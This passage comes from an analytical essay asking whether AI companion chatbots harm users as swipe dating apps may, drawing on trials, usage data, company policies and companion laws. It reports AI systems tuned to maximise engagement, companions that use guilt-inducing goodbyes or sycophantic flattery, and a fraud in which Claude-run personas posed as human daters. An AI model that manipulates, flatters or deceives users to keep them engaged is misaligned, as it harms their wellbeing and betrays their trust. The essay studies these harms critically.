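Scales for measuring dependence on chatbots have problems similar to those of the scales for dating apps. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that researchers have mostly adapted scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or written their own. Some of the new scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who can't finish her work without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep without a message from his Replika could get the same score. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, describes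 research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond, though the programmer might also feel this if the service went down on the day of a deadline.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish how people rely on a companion from what happens to them as a result. They examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were only role-play. Of these histories, 63% showed at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or trusting the companion's judgement over one's own. Twelve histories (10.5%) showed signs of harm to the user or their relationships.

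The first figure can make the problem seem worse than it is, because a history counts if even one message contains a sign, and some histories contain thousands of messages. Only about 10% of users' messages contained such a sign. The second figure could be too low, since people may not tell the chatbot that their marriage is suffering. It could also be too high, because people with more to say about their companions may have been keener to donate their histories. Overreliance often appeared without any visible harm, so a company that treated every sign of it as an emergency would interrupt many people who were fine.

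The 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. The editorial describes this as a proposed distinction, not an established syndrome. The idea yields a useful test because it predicts that these people's distress will last even when an equally capable chatbot is available.

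*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some people adapt quickly to a new chatbot. In the study, 110 companion users talked once a week to a generic chatbot that was new to them. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. But they still had those companions, so the study doesn't show how they would have coped with losing them.

### Applying the four tests

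The first test is unintended use. Teenagers on Reddit have described losing sleep, getting worse grades and damaging their relationships because they couldn't stop using chatbots, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. These accounts fit unintended use, but they can't show how common it is, because people without such problems have little reason to post. The trials reveal little about unintended use because the researchers told participants how much to talk. After Li's trial, students who had texted Sam were less likely to continue than those who had texted a person. That suggests Sam wasn't unusually hard to stop texting, though nobody had tuned it to be. As with swipe apps, none of the researchers compared planned use with actual use.

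Someone who wants comfort tonight will probably get it from an AI companion, but someone who wants to stop being lonely may not achieve that goal. Li's chatbot group did no worse than the journal group, so the chatbot, Sam, didn't set them back, though it didn't help them either. Sam would set users back if they talked to it when they would otherwise have texted a classmate.

Some evidence suggests that people may have come to chatbots for entertainment and stayed for company. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the end of the year-long Character.AI study, the share whose descriptions of them suggested companionship rose from 52% to 66%. But the share who described a chatbot as a supportive companion rose only from 40% to 42%, and a language model had sorted the answers, which were only a few keywords long. Even if some people did come for stories and find a friend, they didn't necessarily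 fail to get what they came for.

The trials suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks does little or no harm to wellbeing on average. The evidence of harm comes from people who chose to use chatbots more, or to use them for company, and pre-existing differences between these people and other users could explain much of it. The averages can't show whether companions cause rare disasters. If a product caused a tragedy for one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no cases. Nguyen and colleagues describe the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI character and withdrawn from his life offline. Kirk and colleagues studied only adults and monitored them for safety, so their trial provides little evidence about unsupervised teenagers.

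The most direct evidence is about design. Kirk and colleagues showed that making a chatbot warmer causes people to become more attached to it and to want more AI companionship later. They did not find that greater warmth lowered wellbeing, so the trial supports one part of the critics' argument but not the whole pattern of harm. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that part of the relationship comes from the users themselves, who came to see a plain chatbot much as they saw companions they had chosen.

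Chai and Meta could have tested the effects of engagement tuning itself by adding a short survey about loneliness, sleep and time with friends to their A/B tests. The answers would have been a much better guide to harm than any data outsiders have been able to collect.

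## How far the comparison between the two products holds

Critics cite swipe apps because these apps have a much longer record than AI companions. But that record helps predict the effects of AI companions only if both products share whatever caused the harm.

### When a precedent supports a prediction

Suppose several customers fall ill after eating a restaurant's seafood curry, and the restaurant across the street serves the same dish. If the cause was a broken fridge at the first restaurant, the curry across the street is no more dangerous than before. If the cause was a batch of mussels from a supplier both restaurants use, customers across the street are at risk even if the cook there puts them in a soup.

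An earlier product therefore supports a prediction of harm from a later one when four things are true:

- the earlier product caused harm
- a particular feature was responsible
- the later product has that feature
- nothing else about the later product cancels the feature's effect

Swipe apps are a precedent for companions only if their design harms users, companions share the feature responsible, and nothing cancels that feature's effect. The first two conditions are in doubt. Someone might give the first a 40% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third an 80% chance if both are true. The chance that the precedent holds would then be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16%. The chance that companions do harm could still be much higher, because they may harm users in other ways, but swipe apps would not be evidence of that.

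How far the comparison holds also depends on which feature of dating apps harmed daters. Ershov and colleagues think the apps reduced marriages by making it easier to keep looking for a partner. If they're right, that mechanism doesn't apply to AI companions, which don't show users potential partners. Harm from tuning for engagement could carry over to companions, but critics would need evidence that this tuning, rather than the supply of potential partners, hurt daters.

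Knox and colleagues leave a similar gap. They describe how causes such as commercial incentives might shape the traits of AI companions, and how those traits might lead to harms such as reduced autonomy, but they present every link as a hypothesis for others to test.

The four conditions apply equally to anyone who finds the record of swipe apps reassuring. Evidence that years of swiping did little harm on average would be reassuring about AI companions only if companions have no harmful feature that swipe apps lack.

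### Six differences

None of the studies described so far compared the two products directly, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how each product works.

| Swipe app | AI companion | Harm from the companion | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is usually a person outside the app | The conversation can be the goal | Less likely for people who want company, more likely for people who want a partner | Time spent either serves the goal or delays it |
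| Matches are scarce | Attention is constant | Could go either way | Less compulsive checking, more crowding out |
| Many short visits | Often longer conversations | More likely | Lost sleep and fewer free evenings |
| Other people reject the user | The companion rarely does | Less likely at first | Fewer blows to self-esteem, but perhaps less patience with people later |
| Finding a partner ends the search | Nothing ends the conversation | More likely | Use continues out of habit or guilt |
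| The interface is largely fixed | Replies adapt to each user | More likely if the company tunes for engagement | The company can shape every message |

Some of the best-supported harms of swipe apps don't apply to AI companions. Sexual assaults and sexually transmitted infections rose among fraternity and sorority members after Tinder's launch, but talking to a chatbot exposes nobody to either. Companions also have their own dangers. In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits brought by families whose children had died by suicide or come to other harm after using the app, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). The settlements don't establish that the app caused the harm, but critics could hardly have predicted such cases from Tinder.

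AI companions may displace more time with other people than dating apps do. Someone who swipes for half an hour a day spends seven hours on the app in two weeks, but a single three-hour date makes up for nearly half of that. Time spent with a companion doesn't lead to meeting anyone. However, only 7% of the more than 5,000 American adults in a Pew survey said chatbots hurt their relationships, while 6% said they helped and 35% said they did neither, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). These answers are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because people may not notice when a chatbot replaces an evening with friends.

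The contrast between short visits to dating apps and long conversations with companions is not clear-cut. *State of dating apps*, a report from the analytics company Adjust, puts the average dating app session at 11.5 minutes in 2025, down from 13.2 the year before, but participants in Bonilla-Zorita and colleagues' study averaged a minute and a half per launch. Adjust may count several launches close together as one session, or its users may be different. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that visitors to romantic and sexual companion websites, the companions closest in purpose to dating apps, stayed for less time and returned less often than people using companions that also offered coaching or personal support. The paper suggests that the romantic and sexual products were not yet good enough to meet demand, in which case use should rise as they improve.

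Most people leave a swipe app for reasons other than finding a partner. Adjust reports that 6% of new dating app users were still active thirty days after installing. Few of the other 94% can have started a relationship that quickly, so most must have lost interest or given up. People can also lose interest in a chatbot.

The lack of a natural end probably matters more once a user is attached. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Guilt of this kind gives users a reason to stay that swipe apps don't. The researchers point to a possible remedy in Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s. Some died if neglected, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion app could include a similar ending.

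The last difference in the table is probably the most important. A dating company that wants more return visits can choose whose profile Carla sees, but Dan writes his own messages to her. A companion company that wants more return visits can train the chatbot that writes the messages. It can also use that control to help users. For example, Axios describes an Intuition Robotics bot that reminds users to connect with other people.

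Companion apps also have a fixed interface around the chat, which looks much like that of dating apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps by using them first as a new user and then as a paying subscriber. All five used in-app currencies. Replika, Linky and Paradot rewarded people for opening the app each day, and Linky placed that reward on the screen that sells subscriptions. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. The plaintiffs in the Match Group lawsuit complained of similar game-like features and "pay-to-play". If features like these harmed daters, the precedent would apply directly, but the study recorded which features the companion apps contained and did not measure their effects on users.

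### A spouse, some practice, or only the companion

Rosa is looking for a husband on a swipe app and has started talking to a companion in the evenings. The companion can't introduce her to anyone. It might cheer her up enough to keep looking after a bad date, or it might make her search less. If the companion lowered her monthly chance of finding a partner from 8% to 6%, and she never gave up, her average search would lengthen from 12.5 months to nearly 17. She would then reach her goal late, as George did, and that delay is the second part of the harm pattern. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot made people keener on AI companionship, but they did not measure whether anyone dated less.

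Using a companion could also reduce the number of men willing to date Rosa, a risk that swipe apps don't pose. In a Match Group survey reported by Axios, two in five singles said they would refuse to date someone who uses a companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Match Group has an interest in the answer, and people are often less strict in practice than in surveys, but the risk remains if even some of them mean it.

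Tomas finds it hard to talk to strangers and uses a companion to practise. Like someone using a dating app to find a partner, he has a goal outside the product, and the better the practice works, the less he needs it. A company that optimises for return visits gains if he improves slowly. The argument about swipe apps' incentives therefore fits Tomas better than most companion users.

Tomas also misses the feedback that swipe apps provide. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, daters who learned that they were unpopular edited their profiles and became less selective. A companion that acts fascinated by everything Tomas says gives him no such reason to adjust. Huamani (2026), in *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn’s modern-day Cyrano*, describes Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco who is comfortable talking to people in person but finds it difficult to start conversations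 on dating apps, so she asks chatbots how to do it. Unlike Tomas, she gets feedback, because whether her matches reply helps her judge the advice.

Some of the companion users Yuan and colleagues interviewed said they had become more confident with people, so practice with a companion may work for some. A fair test for Tomas would be whether he talks to more people three months later and how those conversations go, rather than how many hours he has practised.

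Uma wants only the companion and has no other goal it could keep her from reaching, so the argument that swipe apps keep people from finding partners does not apply to her. She is more like Ivan, who wanted casual dates and got them. The companion could harm Uma only by leading her to use it more than she intends or by lowering her wellbeing.

Even if Uma is glad of her companion, it could still be harming her. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal and Bogucka, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. Posts that treated the companion as a soulmate were associated with emotional support, but also with manipulation, distress and strong attachment. The study inferred all of this from the text, and people who post about their companions may have unusually intense relationships with them. Still, support and distress can evidently go together.

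The three aims can also change. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old from Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. If using the chatbot caused this change, it is a goal shift, but Vera didn't give up an earlier goal. For Rosa, the same change would mean losing what she came for, unless she no longer wanted it.

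### Dating apps filled with AI personas

Some products are both a dating app and a companion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Three in four profiles were AI personas, which the studio ran on Claude. The others belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins.

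In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked with more than 4,700 personas. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no conversation revealed the deception or the payments. The same messages could therefore please Uma, who knows she is talking to software, and waste a year of Rosa's life. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need to know what the app had told its users and what those users were looking for, as well as what the chats said.

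The case resembles an extreme version of the stalling app in the leaving-rate model. A persona can't become a real partner, and the gig workers were there to earn money, so users had almost no chance of leaving with one. The studio could also control rewards in a way that an honest dating company can't, because its software invented likes and visitors, whereas a real match needs another person's approval. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot.

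This was a fraud, so it is a poor guide to companions that are open about what they are. Honest labelling would have prevented most of the harm to people like Rosa, and would probably have put off most of the customers. But apps that admit to using AI don't always show users whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky sent users many unsolicited messages, some apparently from human users and some from AI characters, without making clear which were which.

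### Hours spent on companions and on dating apps

Americans now spend about two and a half times as long on AI companion apps as on dating apps, according to estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower that the trade site DatingNews reports.

| Type of app | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | 580 million hours | 705 million hours | +22% |
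| Dating and social discovery | 330 million hours | 280 million hours | −15% |

Much depends on what counts as a companion app, and the press release for Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) contains neither these figures nor a definition. According to Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025), Appfigures, another analytics firm, includes any app in which people interact with ready-made or user-created characters meant to have a personality. If Sensor Tower's definition is similar, users may have spent many of the 705 million hours on role-play and interactive stories. DatingNews also reports that 12% of 18-to-24-year-olds in Sensor Tower's survey had used a companion app in the previous three months, and that only a third of those users (about 4% of the age group) wanted companionship from it.

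DatingNews adds that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. This is probably a mix-up with Sensor Tower's projection of such a rise, from 17.2 billion hours to 36 billion, for generative AI apps of all kinds.

A total also doesn't show how much each person uses these apps. The American figure comes to about 7.8 million hours a day, which could be 5 million people talking for 94 minutes each or 31 million people talking for 15 minutes each. Only the first would suggest heavy use is typical.

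In the table, time on companions rose by 125 million hours, while time on dating apps fell by 50 million. Even if every hour that dating apps lost went to companions, the other 75 million came from somewhere else. The decline in dating app use may also have nothing to do with chatbots, since Tinder was already losing users. The table therefore doesn't show that companions are drawing people away from dating.

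Sensor Tower's explanation is that a dating app user leaves after a successful match, while a companion offers "an ongoing relationship". But it also found that dating apps keep more of their new users early on. Companions may therefore lose many users quickly and take up a lot of time from those who stay. If so, the average user would be a poor guide to who is at risk.

### Social media and gambling as precedents

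Social media may be a better precedent than swipe apps, mainly because its companies, like those that make companions, can adapt what each person sees to hold their attention, and its users often want nothing outside the product. A feed also has no natural end, like a conversation with a companion. Talkie, a companion app, earns most of its money from advertising, as social networks do. However, a companion writes its own messages rather than selecting from other people's posts, so tuning could have more effect on a companion than on a feed.

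Social media would also provide much more evidence. People spent nearly 2.5 trillion hours on social media apps in 2025, according to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps*. With so many users, researchers can look for effects too small or rare to show up in a trial of 2,000 people. But any harm they find has to meet the same four conditions. If teenagers feel worse on a social network because they compare themselves with their classmates, that cause is absent from a private conversation with a chatbot.

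The strongest reason to prefer gambling as the precedent is that some companion apps contain it. Rauh and colleagues found slot-machine games in Linky, along with "gacha" games, in which users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity. The rewards are intermittent in the strict sense, and people can pay for another try. Research on slot machines should apply to these games with little adjustment.

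The comparison to gambling applies less well to conversations with a companion. A companion answers every time, and the user doesn't stake anything on the answer. The closest feature to a slot machine's lever is the button that replaces a disappointing reply with a new one, which may be better or worse. If people came back for that gamble, more reliably good replies should make the app less attractive. At Chai, training the chatbot to give replies that users didn't want to replace raised thirty-day retention by about a quarter. Chai wasn't testing the gambling theory, but the result is easier to explain if people return because they like the replies.

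Different uses of chatbots may also need different precedents. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people are drawn into pursuing one question after another. Role-play resembles video games, and the rabbit holes resemble late-night browsing. Only pseudosocial companionship has much to do with dating, and even there, the swipe-app record applies least to people who want a companion for its own sake.

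Social media is the closer precedent for companions in general because in both, the company can keep adjusting what each user sees, which is the feature most likely to matter. Gambling is the closer precedent for Linky's card draws, which a regulator could restrict under gambling rules without first deciding whether talking to a chatbot is addictive.

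## Whether time spent and return visits can be good targets

Chai trained its chatbot to bring people back, but nobody could tell from the company's figures whether the chatbot had become better or just more compulsive to use. The case against optimising for engagement depends on how often extra use reflects extra value and whether any other target would work better.

### The case for engagement

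People go back to restaurants they like. A return visit takes time they could have spent elsewhere, so it is better evidence of value than a polite compliment. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives this reason for tracking whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Companies can also measure return visits for every user straight away, while most people ignore surveys.

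A company that counts visits also doesn't have to decide what is good for its customers. Uma, who wants only her companion, might reasonably resent a company that judged its app by how many friends she made.

Some benefits need repeated use. Tomas won't get over his fear of talking to strangers after one evening of practice, so a companion can help him only if he comes back to it. But this justifies only as much use as the benefit requires. If a course of physiotherapy needs ten sessions, the benefits of those ten don't justify selling the patient an eleventh.

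Companies also have to cover their costs, and users lose their companions if the maker fails, as Soulmate's users did. But engagement doesn't guarantee that a company will stay in business. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 despite having what the court filings called "a large and engaged user base" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The company blamed high costs and possible legal liabilities, among other things.

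Every chatbot reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee becomes less profitable the longer they talk. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its customers but not to prolong their conversations. A company that sells advertising, such as the one behind Talkie, may want to do both.

### Why the measure gets worse under pressure

People sometimes use a product more than they want to, and usage logs include those unwanted hours. This matters more once a company tries to increase usage. A measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

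Suppose each change that a company might make to its chatbot adds *q* return visits a month by making it better and *p* visits by making it harder to resist. (Either number can be negative.) If *q* and *p* are unrelated and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of any gain in visits that comes from quality is, on average,

Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*p*)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. While the chatbot still has obvious faults, quality might vary as much as pull from one change to another, and half of a typical gain would come from quality. After the engineers have fixed those faults, pull might vary three times as widely as quality. Quality would then account for only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the gain. A change that added five visits a month would owe 2.5 of them to quality early on and 0.5 later, but both changes would look equally successful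 in an A/B test.

Users in this example still gain a little on average. They lose when the thing that brings them back also makes the product worse, as a guilt-inducing goodbye might.

Return visits and session length also fail in different ways. A target for session length rewards a companion that keeps Lena up past her bedtime. A target for return visits rewards one that makes her check her phone at work, but doesn't directly reward keeping her up late. For a dating app, return visits are a reasonable sign of success with Ivan, who wants casual dates, but a poor one with Rosa, who wants a husband.

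### Separating value from poor self-control

To detect self-control problems, economists compare what people choose in advance with what they do when the time comes. Suppose Yusuf plans on Sunday to spend 30 minutes on Instagram the next evening, then spends 50. If he exceeds his plan every day and wants help stopping, he probably has a self-control problem, because if he simply enjoyed spending 50 minutes there, he would have planned to. One long evening proves little, since a friend may have posted wedding photographs.

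*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people got both, some one and some neither.

The first was a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people cut their use, paid for three weeks. During those weeks, people who could earn it used the apps 56 minutes less a day, a fall of 39%. Their use was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is habit-forming, because otherwise it should have returned to normal when the payments stopped.

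Habits can be good, as with exercising or reading, so the other treatment was meant to detect poor self-control. It let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day, and most of them couldn't override a limit immediately. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits, which they would have no reason to do if they were happy with their own use.

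The researchers also asked people to predict their future use. Those who got neither treatment kept underestimating it slightly, by about six minutes a day. Studies of swipe apps and companions lack this comparison between expected and actual use.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the model assumes that giving in today also makes people want more tomorrow. It also depends on assumptions about how habits fade, so it is less certain than the 22-minute figure.

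In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while studies of individual platforms put the value of each to its users at between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. People can therefore use something too much and still be far better off with it than without it, so a company can't answer a complaint about the wasted third of use by pointing to the total value of its product.

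Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. The bonus raised overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but it had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

These numbers may not apply to everyone. The participants were adults who volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements at the start of the pandemic. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched the use they considered ideal, and the researchers think simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

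### The same experiment on Tinder and Replika

On a swipe app, researchers would need to let people limit launches as well as minutes, because regular users open the apps often and briefly. They would also have to keep surveying people who left. A user who stayed off Tinder after the bonus ended might have broken a habit, found a girlfriend or given up on dating, and his phone would record the same drop in use in each case. The surveys should also ask about dates, since people might waste less time swiping but also meet fewer partners.

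On a companion app, a closing time might be more useful than a daily limit, because the worst overuse may happen at night. Researchers would have to exempt people in crisis from any lock and provide them with human help. They would also need to track use of other chatbots, or someone who moved from Replika to ChatGPT would appear to have cut back.

The most informative version would combine limits with Chai's kind of test. The company would give half its users a companion tuned for engagement and the other half an untuned one, and let everyone set time limits for the following week. If tuning made the companion more valuable, people with the tuned version should allow themselves more time. If they used it more but set stricter limits, the tuning would be exploiting poor self-control. Allcott and colleagues want courts and regulators to draw a similar distinction between addictive features,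 which users would reject if they chose in advance, and merely engaging ones. The test could still miss people who don't recognise that they have a problem.

### Asking whether the date went well

Hinge's slogan implies that the target should be getting people off the app. Hinge says in its app store listing that people are too busy matching to meet, and lists "how we get you off Hinge". Counting deletions would be a bad way to measure this, because people also delete an app when they are sick of it, so Hinge could reach the target by making the app worse.

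In October 2018, Hinge started asking people about their dates. After two users swap phone numbers in the app, a feature called We Met waits four days, the average time before such couples meet, according to *Hinge's Newest Feature* (Elite Daily). It then asks at most two questions. According to VentureBeat, these cover whether the two people met, enjoyed the date and plan another, and neither sees the other's answers. CNN (2018) reported that Hinge uses the answers to recommend future matches and to identify people who behave badly.

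Using people's answers about their dates as the target rewards good first dates, which are much closer to what Rosa wants than minutes of swiping, but it doesn't reward marriage. A man who has a good first date with a different woman every week and never calls back could generate many positive answers. To reward lasting relationships over a series of good first dates, Hinge would have to ask again after six months, when many of the happiest couples will have deleted the app.

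A company could also improve its score without improving anyone's dates. It could show the question mainly to users likely to be pleased, or stop recommending shy users whose first dates tend to go badly. An outside auditor could make this harder by choosing a random sample of all users, including those who have left, and publishing how many replied.

There is little evidence that the feature works. In Hinge's early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second, according to Engadget (2018). If both members of every couple answered, the share of couples in which both wanted a second date could be anywhere from 44% to 72%. These results don't show whether using the answers improved Hinge's recommendations. To test that, the company would have to use the answers for a random half of its users and compare their later dates with everyone else's.

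A companion app could ask people what they wanted when they joined and check three months later whether they had got it. Tomas could say whether he now talks to more strangers. Uma might answer that she wanted company and has it, and the company should count her as a success even if she uses the app every night. Because aims change, the company would have to let people change their answers. It would also have to keep the original answers, or it could persuade Rosa that she never wanted a husband and then count her as a success.

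### Ratings given the next day

A next-day rating measures whether people are glad they spent the time. It would reward a conversation that a user still values in the morning and penalise one she regrets because it kept her up an hour too late. After withdrawing a sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time.

Some evidence suggests that people's considered answers contain information that isn't in usage logs. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, both treatments helped people more if they had said at the start that they wanted to cut back. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's enjoyment of the warm chatbot faded as their attachment grew, so a company that tracked enjoyment could notice a problem it would miss by tracking only return visits. However, none of the published trials covered here trained a companion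 on delayed ratings.

Flattery could also inflate delayed ratings. A man whose companion tells him every night that he is right and his colleagues are wrong might still give it top marks the next morning. People who are fond of a companion may rate it generously out of loyalty, particularly if it has told them that their ratings matter to it. Asking "Did you stay longer than you wanted to?" is safer than asking whether the companion was good, because a loyal user can answer yes without criticising it.

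### Time with other people

Optimising a companion for the time its user spends with friends and family would directly reward it for not crowding them out. The companion could suggest phoning a sister, or end a chat when somebody comes to the door.

But more time with other people isn't always better. For a dating app, a frightening date would count as much as a lovely one. An AI companion would score worse if Uma was content alone, and someone with a violent partner might be safer spending less time with them. The company would also have to know a lot about its users' lives outside the app. If it relied on their own reports, its chatbot could pester them into exaggerating, and if it relied on phone locations, it would count a ride on a crowded bus as time spent with other people.

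The evidence also suggests that time with other people can change independently of loneliness. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants became slightly less lonely while socialising slightly less. In the year-long Character.AI study, the estimated effect of crowding out on wellbeing was tiny. Time with other people is probably more useful as a warning sign than as a target. If it fell sharply among people given a new version of a chatbot, but not among those who kept the old one, the company would have good reason to stop and find out why.

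### Easy endings

A company could also measure how quickly people leave after saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments showed that the wording of a single reply can change this. It is the easiest of these measures to enforce because outsiders can check it without the company's help by sending goodbyes to its chatbot, as the researchers did.

It would also be easy to get around. A companion could keep a story at its most exciting point so that users never said goodbye, or it could accept the goodbye politely and send a notification ten minutes later. Any test would have to include what happens before and after the goodbye. Dating apps need a different test, such as counting the steps it takes to pause an account or cancel a subscription.

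Making it easy to end a session respects a decision the user has already made, so it needs less justification than most rules. There is no evidence yet on whether it makes people happier or better rested.

### Limits and reminders

A limit is a restriction rather than a target, and it can be combined with almost any target. The best evidence for limits is the 22-minute fall in use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, though the accompanying rise in wellbeing of 0.04 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

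A limit on app use may do nothing if people can lift it with a tap, but if they can't lift it at all, they may be locked out when they need the app. A short wait might be enough if temptation passes quickly. In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people limits that they could extend immediately, after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. Allcott and colleagues say that the right delay is an open question, and that most tools built into phones let users override a limit immediately.

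For the National Day of Unplugging in 2019, Hinge let users turn off, for 24 hours, the section where they find new people (Reints, 2019, *Why Dating App Hinge Wants You to Shut Your Phone Off*). This was a very mild limit, and because it was optional and lasted only a day, it was closer to a publicity event than a test.

Companies can also abuse limits by selling a way around them. Tinder caps free swipes and charges to lift the cap, and some companion apps do the same with free messages. Such a cap may shorten some people's sessions, but the company profits when people pay to get past it. A limit that serves users should be one they chose and can't pay to remove.

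Because each of these measures can be gamed, a company would do better to combine them than to replace one with another. It could adopt a change only if return visits rose without an increase in the share of people who said they had used the product more than they wanted to. A change that raised return visits purely by keeping people up at night should then fail.

### What chatbot companies have done

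In August 2025, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent than about whether users "leave the product having done" what they came for, and that less time is often a sign of success, but it still counts return visits. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions in the same announcement.

In January 2026, as it prepared to test advertising, OpenAI made a firmer promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). According to a column on Advisor Perspectives (2026), this promise is harder to keep than the company's other advertising pledges. The doubt is reasonable, because more time means more chances to show an advertisement. A company could also keep the promise while training its chatbot to bring people back more often, and outsiders can't verify the promise without seeing which results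 the company uses to decide whether to release a new version.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It reminds them to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and they or their parents can set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI also strengthened the measures that stop the chatbot from expressing personal feelings towards users. Given what Kirk and colleagues found about warmth, this may do more to limit attachment than a timer would.

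Character.AI went further. It already told all users when they had been talking for an hour, as TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported. In October 2025, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and by 25 November it had ended open-ended chat for them (Fortune, 2025), though they could still use characters to make videos and stories. The change affected about a tenth of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The article quotes the company's reasons, which included questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", so the company was responding to a concern about chatting itself as well as about harmful messages.

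The change removed teenagers' access to the chats instead of altering the design, so it took away any comfort the chats gave them along with any harm. No one has published a comparison of how these teenagers were doing before and after.

Voluntary policies also depend on who owns the company. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the firm Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. The new owner will receive the accounts and chat histories of adults but not of under-18s. The buyer says it will maintain the platform's safety standards. A court still has to approve the sale, with hearings due on 7 and 8 December.

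### What the laws cover

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Most of what they require concerns crises and disclosure.

| Rule | Who it protects | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| New York: a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm | All users | Crises |
| New York: a notice at the start, and every three hours, that the companion is not human | All users | Disclosure |
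| California: a procedure for preventing and responding to suicidal content | All users | Crises |
| California: a notice that the companion is an AI | Anyone it could mislead, and known minors | Disclosure |
| California: a reminder to take a break every three hours | Known minors | Engagement |

Only the last rule is about engagement, and it is weak. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never see the reminder. New York's three-hour notice might also interrupt a long session, but its purpose is to tell people they are talking to an AI, which most Replika users already know.

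An earlier draft of the California bill was much closer to the argument from swipe apps. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The part about unpredictable rewards would have suited Linky's card draws, but the part about encouraging more use could also have covered a companion that reminded Tomas to practise.

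Rules for social media deal with engagement more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from showing under-18s algorithmically selected feeds without a parent's consent, as Allcott and colleagues explain. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to go to trial, Los Angeles jurors found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. If such verdicts are upheld and extended to chatbots, companies would have to consider the cost of harmful tuning even where no statute mentions it.

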